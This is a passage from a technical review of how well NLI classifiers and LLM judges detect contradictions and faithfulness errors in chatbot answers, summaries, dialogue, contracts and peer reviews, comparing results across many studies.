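The inconsistency score from the wargame study is 0.69 for both models, because 31 of each model's 45 pairs have members in different clusters. A perfect contradiction detector would flag none of the first model's pairs and all 31 of the second's.

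Zhao and colleagues soften the entailment requirement instead. They score each pair with a formula equivalent to D-SMART's, which gives a neutral label half credit, and then arrange the answers in nested groups. The consistent model scores 1.60 bits and the other scores 2.05.

### The shortest and longest correct answers

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) ran a larger test in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They took questions from a public collection of real search queries and sampled 20 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. They used a larger language model to compare each answer with the reference, and discarded those that did not match. For each question, they then paired the shortest remaining answer with the longest. This gave 1,000 pairs that agreed on the fact but differed as much as possible in length. The NLI model's entailment probability, averaged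 over both directions, was only 0.291.

On the same pairs, their own measure averaged 0.801. It uses an encoder, a model that turns a question and one answer into a list of numbers, and scores two answers by how similar their lists are. They trained the encoder on sets of three answers to one question, two correct and one incorrect, and penalised it unless the two correct answers were more similar to each other than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2.

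The gap between 0.291 and 0.801 is not good evidence that the NLI model is much worse than the encoder. The NLI model's score is a probability and the encoder's is a similarity, so they are not on the same scale, and the encoder had been trained on answers from the same chatbot to questions from the same collection. A useful measure must also give low scores to answers that disagree. The encoder averaged 0.45 on pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as Darwin and Alfred Wallace, but Hoche and colleagues ran the NLI model only on agreeing pairs in these tests.

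If the two directions average 0.291, neither can average more than 0.582. A perfect classifier would give close to 1 when the long answer is the premise. In the other direction, it would give close to 0 if the long answer adds a fact and close to 1 if it only rewords the short one. Its average would be at least about 0.5, so the extra detail can't explain the whole shortfall.

A second test suggests that the form of the answers affects the score. Hoche and colleagues paired 1,000 full-sentence answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the bare reference, "Paris". The extra words mostly repeat the question, so they add nothing for a reader who has seen it. The NLI model averaged 0.265. Their encoder scored only 0.574, so these fragments were hard for it too.

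Semantic entropy also singled out wrong answers better when Hoche and colleagues computed it with their encoder instead of the NLI model. The chance that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one rose from 61% to 73%, averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets. On one dataset, WebQuestions, the NLI version scored 49%, no better than chance. Spotting wrong answers is a different task from auditing consistency, but both start from the same pairwise comparisons.

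### Canberra with embellishments

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran into the same problem while building a router, a program that decides when to pass a question from a small language model to a larger one. Their router used disagreement among the small model's answers as a warning sign. They clustered the answers with a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, using a cut-off of 0.5 in both directions, and divided the entropy by its maximum so that the score ran from 0 to 1.

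Almost all the answers to a question about the capital of Australia agreed on Canberra, but several of them added false details, such as the wrong region or invented history and statistics. The score rose to 1.0, which normally means that every answer is in its own cluster. If nine of ten answers had said Canberra in the same words and the tenth had said Sydney, the score would have been 0.14. The added details therefore raised the score about seven times as much as one answer naming a different city would have.

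The NLI model made no mistake here. "Canberra" does not entail an invented history, and two different inventions may well contradict each other. Someone looking for fabricated claims would want to know about these inventions, but they are noise to someone auditing decisions, so Pishehvar and colleagues cut each answer down to its final statement before clustering.

An answer like "Canberra" is a claim only when read with the question, so they put each answer into a template of the form "Question: ... Answer: ...". This lowered the entailment probabilities, even for answers with nearly identical wording, and raised the entropy. They attribute this to the template being unlike anything in MNLI, and they turned the template off by default.

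Both findings come from a bug log that gives no counts, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. The template matters beyond this project because Zhao and colleagues also join the question to each answer before running their NLI model, as do the standard methods that Hoche and colleagues tested. But when Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without the question, it became slightly worse at helping to detect wrong answers. A model that has learned to use the question benefits from it, but an MNLI classifier has had no such training.

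### Why short answers do much better

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They took 100 questions from the same source of search queries, Natural Questions, sampled ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B and clustered them with a large DeBERTa model. Claude 4.5 then checked whether each cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters differed in meaning. The researchers reviewed its verdicts by hand and arrived at a clustering accuracy of 94%. If that means 94 of the 100 questions, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 87% to 97%. Reviewing a model's verdicts is also a weaker check than labelling the clusters without seeing those verdicts.

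Differences in method may explain why the same chatbot, questions from the same source and a closely related classifier gave 94% in one study and 0.291 in another. Lamb and colleagues showed the chatbot ten sample questions with answers before each new question, which encourages short answers in a uniform style. They also checked whole sets of answers, while Hoche and colleagues picked the two extremes of length. Finally, the clusters depend only on whether a probability exceeds the cut-off, so 0.6 counts as much as 0.99.

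Another comparison between the two studies is consistent with this. Both ran Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at a temperature of 1.0 and used the spread of the clusters to predict wrong answers. The chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one was 76% with the sample answers in the prompt and 68% when the chatbot could answer at any length. The studies also differed in the number of answers per question and in how they graded correctness, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

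Most of the errors that Lamb and colleagues found were false splits. The chatbot had declined to answer in several wordy ways, such as a sentence that began "I am not sure, but...", and the NLI model put these refusals in separate clusters. This is a bad sign for audits of advice, where hedges and disclaimers are far more common than in trivia. The model could easily grade two answers as inconsistent when both leave the choice to the user.

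### Whole paragraphs as the premise

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked chatbots for long answers about people and things with Wikipedia pages, split the main answer into single claims, and checked which of ten further answers supported each claim. A claim that few of the other answers support is more likely to be false. They compared several ways to decide whether an answer supports a claim, using answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. DeBERTa and BERTScore, an older measure of word similarity, both did poorly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better, and the larger GPT-5 had no clear advantage over it.

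In this design, the long text is always the premise and the short claim is the hypothesis, so extra detail in the answer should do no harm, but DeBERTa still did poorly. The experiment measures how well the final uncertainty scores separate true claims from false ones, rather than measuring DeBERTa's errors directly, so a badly chosen cut-off could also have lowered the result. GPT-5-mini also had an easier task, a yes-or-no question about whether the context supported the claim. The experiment didn't compare two long answers with each other, which a consistency audit usually needs to do.

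### Decisions that truncation removes

Long answers can also lose text to truncation, which commonly happens when the premise and hypothesis together exceed 512 tokens. One common setting removes tokens from the end of whichever text is longer until the pair fits. Two 400-token answers would then each lose about 145 tokens, more than a third of their length. Another setting shortens only the hypothesis, which in this example would keep about its first 109 tokens.

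When software shortens advice, it matters a great deal which part it cuts. Two answers might both discuss repair costs and water use for several paragraphs before one recommends repair and the other a new machine. If the software cuts both endings, the classifier compares two similar discussions and can't detect that the recommendations differ. Scoring the pair in both directions doesn't help if the same endings are missing each time.

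Truncation can also create a conflict. An answer might lay out the case for a new machine and then reject it. If the rejection is cut off, the answer would appear to contradict one that recommends repair in its first sentence. In both examples, the verdict would be wrong even with a perfect classifier.

Truncation can't explain the results on short factual answers, which are far below the limit. It probably didn't affect the Canberra case either, because Pishehvar and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens or fewer, and two answers of that length just about fit within the limit. It may have contributed to DeBERTa's poor results on whole paragraphs. Kim and colleagues reduced the risk of truncation by comparing only extracted sentences.

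### Telling length and definition from word cues

A shortcut is a different kind of fault from any of these and would need a different remedy. Better training data might stop a classifier from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, but no training data will make "Charles Darwin" entail the year 1859. The definition of entailment is enough to explain the Einstein and Canberra examples, so they are not evidence for or against a reliance on word cues.

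The shortest-and-longest test can separate the causes when the long answer is the premise. The hypothesis is then short, and most of its words usually appear in the premise. In MNLI both features are associated with entailment, so the known shortcuts should raise the score. The definition also permits entailment, yet the average score was at most 0.582. The most likely remaining cause is that a bare name is very unlike an MNLI hypothesis, although the model that checked the answers may also have missed some wrong ones.

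In the other direction, the long hypothesis contains facts that the short premise lacks, which makes neutral the right label, but its length alone would also push a classifier towards neutral. Hoche and colleagues published only the average of the two directions, so it's impossible to tell how much each cause contributed.

The template problem comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the answers stayed the same and only the text around them changed. The answers were nearly identical, so they had no extra detail to block entailment. Repeating the question in both texts also increased their word overlap, which should have raised the entailment probabilities if the classifier relied on that shortcut. The probabilities fell, so the unfamiliar format must have outweighed any such effect. This is also one of the findings reported without numbers.

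The refusals may have been split because of their wordiness, any differences in their side remarks, or the negation word in phrases like "I am not sure". Lamb and colleagues did not test these causes separately. The experiment with whole paragraphs rules out the definition of entailment as the main cause, but not length, truncation, the cut-off or word cues.

Isolating a shortcut would require changing a single cue in real chatbot answers while keeping their length and content the same, much as Ravuru and Srivastava did with MNLI sentences. None of these four studies did that. They also looked only at entailment, so it is unclear whether the probability it lost went to neutral or to contradiction. Long answers would hardly affect an audit that counts contradictions if most of that probability went to neutral, but if much of it went to contradiction, the audit would report reversals that never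 happened.

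## Accuracy against human labels in dialogue, documents and summaries

Pairs of answers that agree can show how often an NLI model misses agreement, but not how well it recognises a conflict. Measuring that requires people to read the texts and mark the contradictions. Researchers have done this for casual chat, contracts and peer reviews. They have also collected related labels on whether summaries stick to their sources.

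### Dialogue

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a collection of conversations in which speakers contradict themselves. Crowd workers continued the start of an existing conversation so that the last message contradicted something said earlier, then marked the messages it contradicted. The test set has 4,216 conversations. Half contain a contradiction, and three other workers checked each one. A second test set has 764 conversations between a person and a chatbot, and half end with the chatbot contradicting itself.

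The main detector was RoBERTa, with two possible outputs, contradiction and no contradiction. In one design it compared the last message, $u_n$, with each earlier message $u_i$ by the same speaker and kept the highest probability:

$$P_{\text{contradiction}} = \max_i f(u_i, u_n)$$

In the other design it read the whole conversation at once. Guessing would score 50% on either test set.

| Training data | How the detector reads | Accuracy, conversations written by people | Accuracy, conversations with chatbots |
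|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | message by message | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| DECODE | message by message | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| DECODE | all at once | 96.9% | 70.0% |

A detector trained only on SNLI and MNLI does much better than chance on real chatbot contradictions but is wrong about more than a quarter of the conversations. Training on dialogue cut its errors considerably. The detector that read the whole conversation at once had the best score on conversations like those in its training data but the worst on conversations with chatbots.

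Nie and colleagues tested two contradiction detectors on conversations from which they had deleted the contradicted messages, so that the last message no longer conflicted with anything. The message-by-message detector correctly found no contradiction in 78.4% of these conversations, but the all-at-once detector did so in only 34.4%. The all-at-once detector had apparently learned to recognise the kind of message people write when asked for a contradiction. DECODE therefore seems to have annotation artifacts, as SNLI does.

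Test sets that are half contradictions also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In the raw chatbot conversations, people marked only 381 of 8,933 messages as contradictions. The best detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of its flags were correct, or about 280 real contradictions and 900 false alarms. A version trained on four existing NLI collections, without DECODE, found 69%, and 17% of its flags were correct.

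Taking the maximum over many comparisons probably contributes to the false alarms. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 18% over ten comparisons and 87% over 100. An auditor makes 100 comparisons when comparing every sentence pair from two ten-sentence answers. Errors on sentences from the same answer aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

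A detector this noisy can still be informative about averages. Across the chatbots in the study, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions. But this relationship can weaken once developers optimise a chatbot's replies against the detector. Nie and colleagues had one chatbot generate 40 candidate replies at a time and used the detector to choose among them. The share of replies flagged by the detector fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. An auditor using the same detector on that chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it almost never contradicted itself.

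### Whole documents and single sentences

Summarisation researchers ran into the problem of long texts well before anyone audited chatbots for consistency. A faithful summary should follow from its source, so they tried using NLI models to check summaries. Early results were poor, and in one test off-the-shelf models reached 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed a mismatch between training and use. The models were trained on pairs of single sentences, but researchers gave them a whole article as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. In one of their examples, nothing in the article supports the last of the summary's three sentences, yet an NLI model given both full texts assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

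Their remedy was to split the article and the summary into sentences and score every pair. The simpler version takes each summary sentence's highest entailment probability from any article sentence, then averages these probabilities across the summary. The three summary sentences in the example get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would score 0.985.

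The test used six collections of news summaries with human labels. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries a method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. A model trained on MNLI scored 56.4% when it compared whole texts and 70.3% when it compared single sentences. It reached 73.5% when it read the article two sentences at a time and a small trained layer combined the scores. Splitting the article but not the summary gave only 58.7%, because one sentence rarely supports a whole summary. An auditor who split only one of two chatbot answers would have the same problem.

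Length only partly explains the low accuracy. When Laban and colleagues used a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, it scored 72.1% on whole texts, and the best way of splitting the texts raised accuracy only to 74.7%. They also used labelled examples to choose a separate cut-off for each dataset. An auditor with no labels and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 should expect lower accuracy.

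*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) tested whether training on short texts from the right field is enough for judging long ones. It took hypotheses from American court opinions and paired each with a long and a short version of the same premise. On the long premises, the best model trained only on short premises or existing NLI datasets was 5 points less accurate than the best model trained on long ones. The leading systems used only the five paragraphs of each long premise whose words best matched the hypothesis. An algorithm produced the labels, which matched the human label in 88.8% of the cases where two readers agreed.

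A later study challenged the view that NLI models need this extra machinery. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, kept the texts whole and adapted a DeBERTa model that had trained on five NLI collections, including MNLI. They made three changes:

- They trained the model further on hypotheses with an irrelevant remark added and the label unchanged.
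- They scored each text by its entailment probability minus its contradiction probability, which ranks texts exactly as D-SMART's score does.
- They averaged 15 runs, each with a random part of the network switched off.

Across nine collections of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, adaptation raised the chance that a faithful text outscored an unfaithful one from 79.8% to 83.2%, compared with 81.4% for the simpler SummaC method. Most of the improvement came from short conversational replies, including a rise from 81.8% to 92.5% on one dialogue collection. On the five collections of summaries, which involve longer documents, SummaC's splitting method remained at least as good, averaging 80.2% against 79.5% for the adapted model.

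The dialogue results improved partly because the adapted model put less weight on small talk. One test reply read "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", and its source said only that the two kinds are similar. People called the reply faithful because they ignored the remark about loving pancakes, which a strict entailment test would not ignore. The unadapted model tended to give lower scores to replies containing "I", although the human labels in two of the three dialogue collections had almost no relation to that word. Chatbots that give advice also add similar remarks, such as "I understand how frustrating this is".

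### Unsupported text and contradicted text

Steen and colleagues also found that a high contradiction probability was a better sign of an unfaithful text than a low entailment probability. The unadapted model gave about 2,700 faithful texts an entailment probability near zero, but it labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly everything it labelled a contradiction was unfaithful. Laban and colleagues found that, with an MNLI model, their trained version was 72.6% accurate using either entailment or contradiction probabilities alone.

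Both studies count a summary or reply as unfaithful if it adds something that the source doesn't support, even if the addition doesn't conflict with anything. A detector that mistakes an unsupported addition for a contradiction therefore gets credit in these tests, but would raise a false alarm in an audit of decisions. The results may therefore favour audits that count contradictions over those that require entailment less than they seem to.

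*RECOM* (2026) suggests how common such mistakes might be. It compares chatbots' short answers to questions from a Reddit forum with people's replies to the same questions. Depending on the chatbot, an NLI model labelled between 22% and 36% of the pairs as contradictions. The rate was still 23.9% when the answers were randomly matched with replies to other questions. Most of those random pairs should be neutral, since an answer about one question rarely conflicts with a reply to another. For two of the five chatbots, the rate with the right replies was no higher than with random ones. People did not label the pairs, so the share of correct flags is unknown. But the high rate for random pairs is what one would expect from a model that treats any two texts as descriptions of the same scene, as SNLI's annotators did.

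Results on medical text are another reason to be careful with contradiction scores. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three chatbots write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. A small DeBERTa classifier compared each sentence with the trial's record, and one annotator graded 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The classifier's average entailment probability had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall human grade (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). Even if the true correlation is 0.304, the classifier accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks.

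The contradiction score had no statistically significant correlation with the overall grade, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.48. Its clearest correlation was with selective reporting, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.66. A grade of 3 meant that a summary was balanced, so this positive correlation implies that summaries with higher contradiction scores were *less* one-sided, unless Williams reversed one of the scales before the calculation. Williams interprets the correlation the opposite way, as evidence that the score detects one-sided summaries. Negation could explain why balanced summaries would score higher, because they report what a treatment failed to do, often with words like "no" and "not", and a classifier that relies on those words would raise its contradiction score. Williams did not test this explanation.

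### Workplace rules and contracts

Rules are closer to advice than news summaries are, because they tell people what to do. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, say that two clauses contradict each other if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both, which is almost the definition of a decision reversal.

Sami and colleagues tested three collections of documents. The first has 100 personnel policies from a local government, into which they wrote 100 conflicting clauses. The second has 43 regulations from a university, into which they wrote 50. The third has 52 confidentiality agreements, in which independent annotators had marked 409 passages that contradict one of a fixed list of legal statements.

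In their own system, a language model first picks out pairs that might conflict, then another reads each pair along with the five clauses before and after each one. For the first two collections, they also replaced this second step with an NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-base. Their measure is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of conflicts found:

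$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| What judges the candidate pairs | F1, local government | F1, university |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | .611 | .469 |
| GPT-5.1, the two clauses alone | .771 | .705 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | .840 | .869 |
| Phi-4, the two clauses alone | .453 | .165 |
| Phi-4, with surrounding clauses | .747 | .674 |

On the university's regulations, DeBERTa found 38 of the 50 conflicts and raised 74 false alarms. GPT-5.1 with context found 43 and raised 6. Context explains part of that difference. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it raised 29 false alarms, because a general rule can seem to conflict with another clause until the reader sees the exception in the next sentence. Replacing an NLI model with a language model does not guarantee a better audit. Without context, Phi-4, a much smaller language model, did worse than DeBERTa because it accepted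 almost every candidate as a conflict.

The gap was widest on the contracts, where DeBERTa scored .330 and the best language model, Llama-4-Maverick, scored .921. DeBERTa found 212 of the 409 conflicts and raised 664 false alarms. A larger DeBERTa, trained on a broader mix of NLI data, reached only .335. The comparison isn't quite even, since DeBERTa scored every clause while the language models were given only the pairs that had passed the first step. But the contracts also have the most trustworthy labels. Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicts in the other collections by following set patterns, such as reversing an obligation or moving a deadline, and sentences written this way may contain cues of their own.

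DeBERTa detected 39% of the cases in which a specific provision contradicts a general rule, but almost none of those in which two clauses set incompatible deadlines or give final authority to different people. Advice can be reversed in the same ways. For example, "Cancel the card today" and "Wait for the next statement before you cancel" recommend incompatible actions, though both mention cancelling and neither contains a negation word.

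Sami and colleagues also gave language models a whole policy document and asked for all the contradictions in it. The models found more than 90% of them, but under 14% of the contradictions they reported were correct. An LLM judge that reads many long answers in a single prompt might have the same problem.

### Concessions, expectations and reported speech

The wording around a claim can change whether the writer endorses it. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models list facts stated or implied in 30 short passages. People marked each item as stated, deducible or wrong, and a large DeBERTa model trained on MNLI scored each item against its passage.

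The classifier did well on stated facts, with average entailment probabilities between 0.83 and 0.96. For items that people had marked wrong, the average ranged from 0.06 to 0.74, depending on the language model and the source of the passages. People marked few items wrong, so these averages are unstable, but the individual errors are informative:

| Passage | Extracted fact | Classifier | People |
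|---|---|---|---|
| Even though she had homework, Jesse helped Skylar study. | Jesse has homework to do. | contradiction | stated |
| The man anticipated cold weather on his trip. | The man experiences cold weather. | entailment | not implied |
| The sales associate accused the girl of stealing. | The girl steals. | entailment | wrong |

In the first row, the classifier seems to have treated a concession as a denial. In the other two, it treated an expectation and an accusation as facts. De Santis and colleagues picked these examples by reading through mismatches and did not count how often each kind occurs.

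Advice often includes concessions and other people's opinions, which a classifier can misread. For example, an answer might say "Even though a new machine would use less water, you should repair yours." If the classifier reads the first clause as a denial, it will label this answer as contradictory to any answer that says new machines use less water, including one that also recommends repair. Another answer might say "Many shops will tell you to replace it, but a repair is cheaper." A classifier that mistakes the shops' opinion for the chatbot's could label this as entailing "Replace it" and miss the reversal if the chatbot recommends replacement in another answer.

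### The closest matches to a chatbot's advice

Each of these sources resembles advice in a different way. The chatbots in DECODE produced their own contradictions, but in casual chat. In a typical example, a chatbot claims to be a stay-at-home mother and then says it has no children. The workplace rules concern incompatible actions, but the detector compared single clauses in formal language. Neither source contains two long answers to the same request.

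Peer reviews are closer to chatbot decisions, since two reviewers of a scientific paper each write several paragraphs on the same question, with reasons, hedges and a judgment. For *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026), experts read 800 pairs of full reviews from two machine learning conferences and found at least one contradiction in 352 of them. GPT-5.2 missed 29% of those pairs and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. An older classifier built for pairs of review sentences missed 39% and wrongly flagged 34%. The best system, which uses debate among several language models to check each possible conflict, missed 19% and wrongly flagged 16%.

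These error rates may be higher than an auditor would see on ordinary pairs. GPT-4o mini had screened the reviews and passed on only pairs it flagged as possible contradictions, so even the pairs without one were probably hard to judge. The screening may also have excluded subtle conflicts. Kumar and colleagues did not test a detector trained on SNLI and MNLI. Their labels cover matters such as clarity and originality, not the final recommendation. Two reviewers who disagree about a paper's clarity therefore count as contradicting each other even if both would accept it, although that disagreement would be secondary in a decision audit.

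ContraDoc, another benchmark for long texts, has 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 without any. The documents average about 37 sentences, longer than most chatbot answers. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used it to test how well GPT-4o and a Llama model identify the inconsistent sentence, but did not include an NLI detector. Each conflict is also within a single document, whereas an audit has to find conflicts between two.

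As of December 2026, no public collection of long chatbot answers appears to have human labels for decision reversals. Without such labels, nobody can say what share of reversals a detector trained on SNLI and MNLI would catch, or how many consistent pairs of answers it would flag. The nearest substitutes are the rates from chat and workplace rules, but they vary too much between kinds of text for a single correction to work in an audit.

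## Do surface features change which system a grader ranks first?

Auditors usually want to know which of several chatbots is the most consistent. A detector that makes many mistakes can still get this right if the mistakes shift every chatbot's score by the same amount. The comparison goes wrong when the mistakes depend on a stylistic habit that only some of the chatbots have.

Nobody appears to have tested this for decision consistency. The best evidence comes from a related task, checking whether a source text supports a summary or a chatbot's reply. Human ratings exist for many systems (programs that write summaries or replies) on that task, so researchers can compare an automatic grader's ranking of the systems with the human ranking.

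### Copied text and the ranking of summarisers

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reason. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a hypothetical test in which a dialogue grader scores only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do extremely well on that test.

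Their definition has three parts: the grader's score $F$, the human score $H$ and a surface feature $S$. The feature is a spurious correlate if it is correlated with $H$ on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. The grader is spuriously correlated with the feature if two things hold:

- $F$ and $H$ are highly correlated on the usual data but not on the constructed set.
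- $F$ is still correlated with $S$ on the constructed set.

For summaries, the feature studied most closely was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article. Summaries that copy longer passages are more often faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies equally long passages.

Durmus and colleagues tested two entailment-based graders against human ratings of 16 news summarisation systems. FactCC was trained on article sentences that its developers had altered automatically, and DAE on human labels for words and the grammatical links between them. FactCC's scores correlated only 0.36 with the human ratings but 0.59 with density, and DAE's correlated only 0.38 with the ratings but 0.76 with density. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

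They then checked whether a grader and people ranked the same system higher in each pair. They repeated this for systems that paraphrase faithfully, meaning those with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

| What ranks the systems | Pairs in the right order, all systems | Pairs in the right order, faithful paraphrasers |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
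| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on ELECTRA | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Some of the drop would happen with any grader, because systems that all score above 4.5 differ little in faithfulness and small differences are hard to rank. That alone should push accuracy towards 50%, the level expected by chance, but the first four rows are below 50%. In most pairs within this group, the system that copied more had the lower human rating, so a grader that rewards copying would tend to reverse the order. However, the group is small, so a few unusual systems could produce such a result.

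The last two rows are better evidence that copying was the cause. Durmus and colleagues gave the rebuilt grader a second output that predicts density from the network's internal representation of the text. Training then adjusted that representation to help the prediction of faithfulness and hinder the prediction of density. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and accuracy among the faithful paraphrasers rose from 27.7% to 59.2%, which is still poor for choosing between two good systems.

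FactCC and DAE were trained on data made for checking summaries, so their shortcuts may differ from those of a detector trained on SNLI and MNLI. A grader more like that detector, trained on MNLI and then on automatically altered dialogue data, also correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgments (0.37) on replies based on Wikipedia.

In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers trained only on MNLI, using about 12,000 labelled replies from four dialogue systems. The classifiers recognised supported replies much better when the replies copied from the source than when they paraphrased it. The classifiers also tended to accept unsupported replies that shared many words with the source.

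A surface feature can go with higher scores on one dataset and lower scores on another, so an auditor can't assume that it always shifts scores in the same direction. Durmus and colleagues also tested USL-H, which grades the general quality of a reply. Its scores had correlations with reply length of 0.51 and 0.36 on two collections of conversations, and −0.21 on a third.

### Newer graders and near ties

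More recent graders make similar mistakes, but the mistakes affect rankings less. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested two OpenAI models and three smaller trained checkers on 14 datasets. All five tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source.

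On the datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged an average of 26% of system pairs, and the best of the small checkers misjudged 20%. In each error, the grader either found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they showed. No grader reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels.

Someone relying on GPT-4 Turbo to grade one dataset would have named a clear winner among six systems that people rated almost equally. People labeled between 18.6% and 20.4% of each system's sentences as unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 6.3% as unsupported for one system and between 11.2% and 12.7% for the others. When Godbole and Jia counted summaries with at least one unsupported sentence, the system with the 6.3% rate had the highest error rate according to people (49.0%) and the lowest according to GPT-4 Turbo (19.2%). The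 human labels don't rule out a tie, and nothing connects this mistake to copied text.

GPT-4 Turbo still ranked systems better on average. Across six datasets with six systems each, it put about one of the 15 pairs of systems in each dataset in the wrong order, compared with about two for a checker built on RoBERTa.

Both kinds of grader perform poorly on difficult text. *FaithBench* (2024), a deliberately hard collection of summaries by modern language models, reports balanced accuracy between 45% and 58% for twelve detectors. One NLI model scored 50.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest.

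### Harmless edits and empty sentences

Changing the text and seeing how the score changes is a more direct test than correlation, which can't show whether a grader responds to a feature or to something that accompanies it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran this test on four kinds of grader, including SummaC-Conv, the trained version of Laban and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence NLI method.

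The first step was to sort summaries by how well a small neural network could predict their human labels from surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words and how much shorter the summary was than its source. Summaries that the network labelled correctly with high confidence counted as easy, and those it labelled wrongly with high confidence counted as hard. Every grader did worse on the hard summaries. SummaC-Conv and an older grader based on question answering already did much worse on summaries of medium difficulty, while the performance of a prompted GPT-4o-mini dropped less. Part of the drop may come from labelling errors, because a summary that people labelled wrongly is more likely to end up in the hard group.

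In the editing test, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries with known errors, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They also had GPT-4 make changes that should not matter, such as swapping synonyms, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. In a separate test, they added phrases with no factual content, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

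| Type of grader | After a real correction | After an irrelevant source sentence | After an empty phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (SummaC-Conv) | no increase | clear increase | clear increase |
| Models trained for checking facts or text quality (three tested) | increase | often as large as for a correction | clear increase |
| Question answering (QuestEval) | no meaningful increase | little change | little change |
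| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | increase | little change | little change |

For the NLI grader and the three specially trained models, adding an empty phrase raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. In one example, SummaC-Conv scored a summary saying that 147 people were in critical condition at 0.26, and at 0.85 after an empty sentence was added. The empty sentence alone scored 0.99. The gains from empty phrases were often larger than the score difference between summaries by small models and those by much larger ones like GPT-4. A weak system that uses such phrases could therefore rank above a better one, although Ramprasad and Wallace did not test a ranking in which only some systems used them.

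The negation result is closer to the cues in SNLI and MNLI. When GPT-4 reworded a summary to include "not" without changing its meaning, the scores from two of the specially trained models often fell. GPT-4o-mini was also sensitive to this, but much less so.

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness, in that its scores depended partly on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles and altered versions that supported a false claim. It scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the genuine articles and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was true in the real world. If this carries over to audits, an LLM judge might score a chatbot's bad advice as closer to good advice than it is, but the effect in this test was small.

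Other work is less favourable to prompted judges. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct answers by known amounts and found that multi-step factuality pipelines tracked the damage better than LLM judges did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges also respond to style, and that this could disadvantage models that use less formatting.

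### Two graders with nearly opposite rankings

A change of grader can turn a ranking almost upside down. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, compared six systems that explain why a shopper might like a product. They checked each statement in an explanation against statements taken from the shopper's actual review, once with a Llama model and once with a DeBERTa classifier trained on MNLI. Precision here is the average support for the statements that a system generated. These are the results for mobile phones and accessories:

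| System | Precision, Llama | Precision, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% (1st) | 10.4% (6th) |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% (2nd) | 11.0% (5th) |
| CER | 26.0% (3rd) | 18.8% (3rd) |
| PETER | 22.4% (4th) | 16.2% (4th) |
| PEPLER | 21.5% (5th) | 22.4% (2nd) |
| NRT | 11.1% (6th) | 24.8% (1st) |

The two graders order 14 of the 15 pairs differently. XRec also came first with Llama and last with DeBERTa in three of the other four product categories. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since there were almost 29,000 test cases for phones alone.

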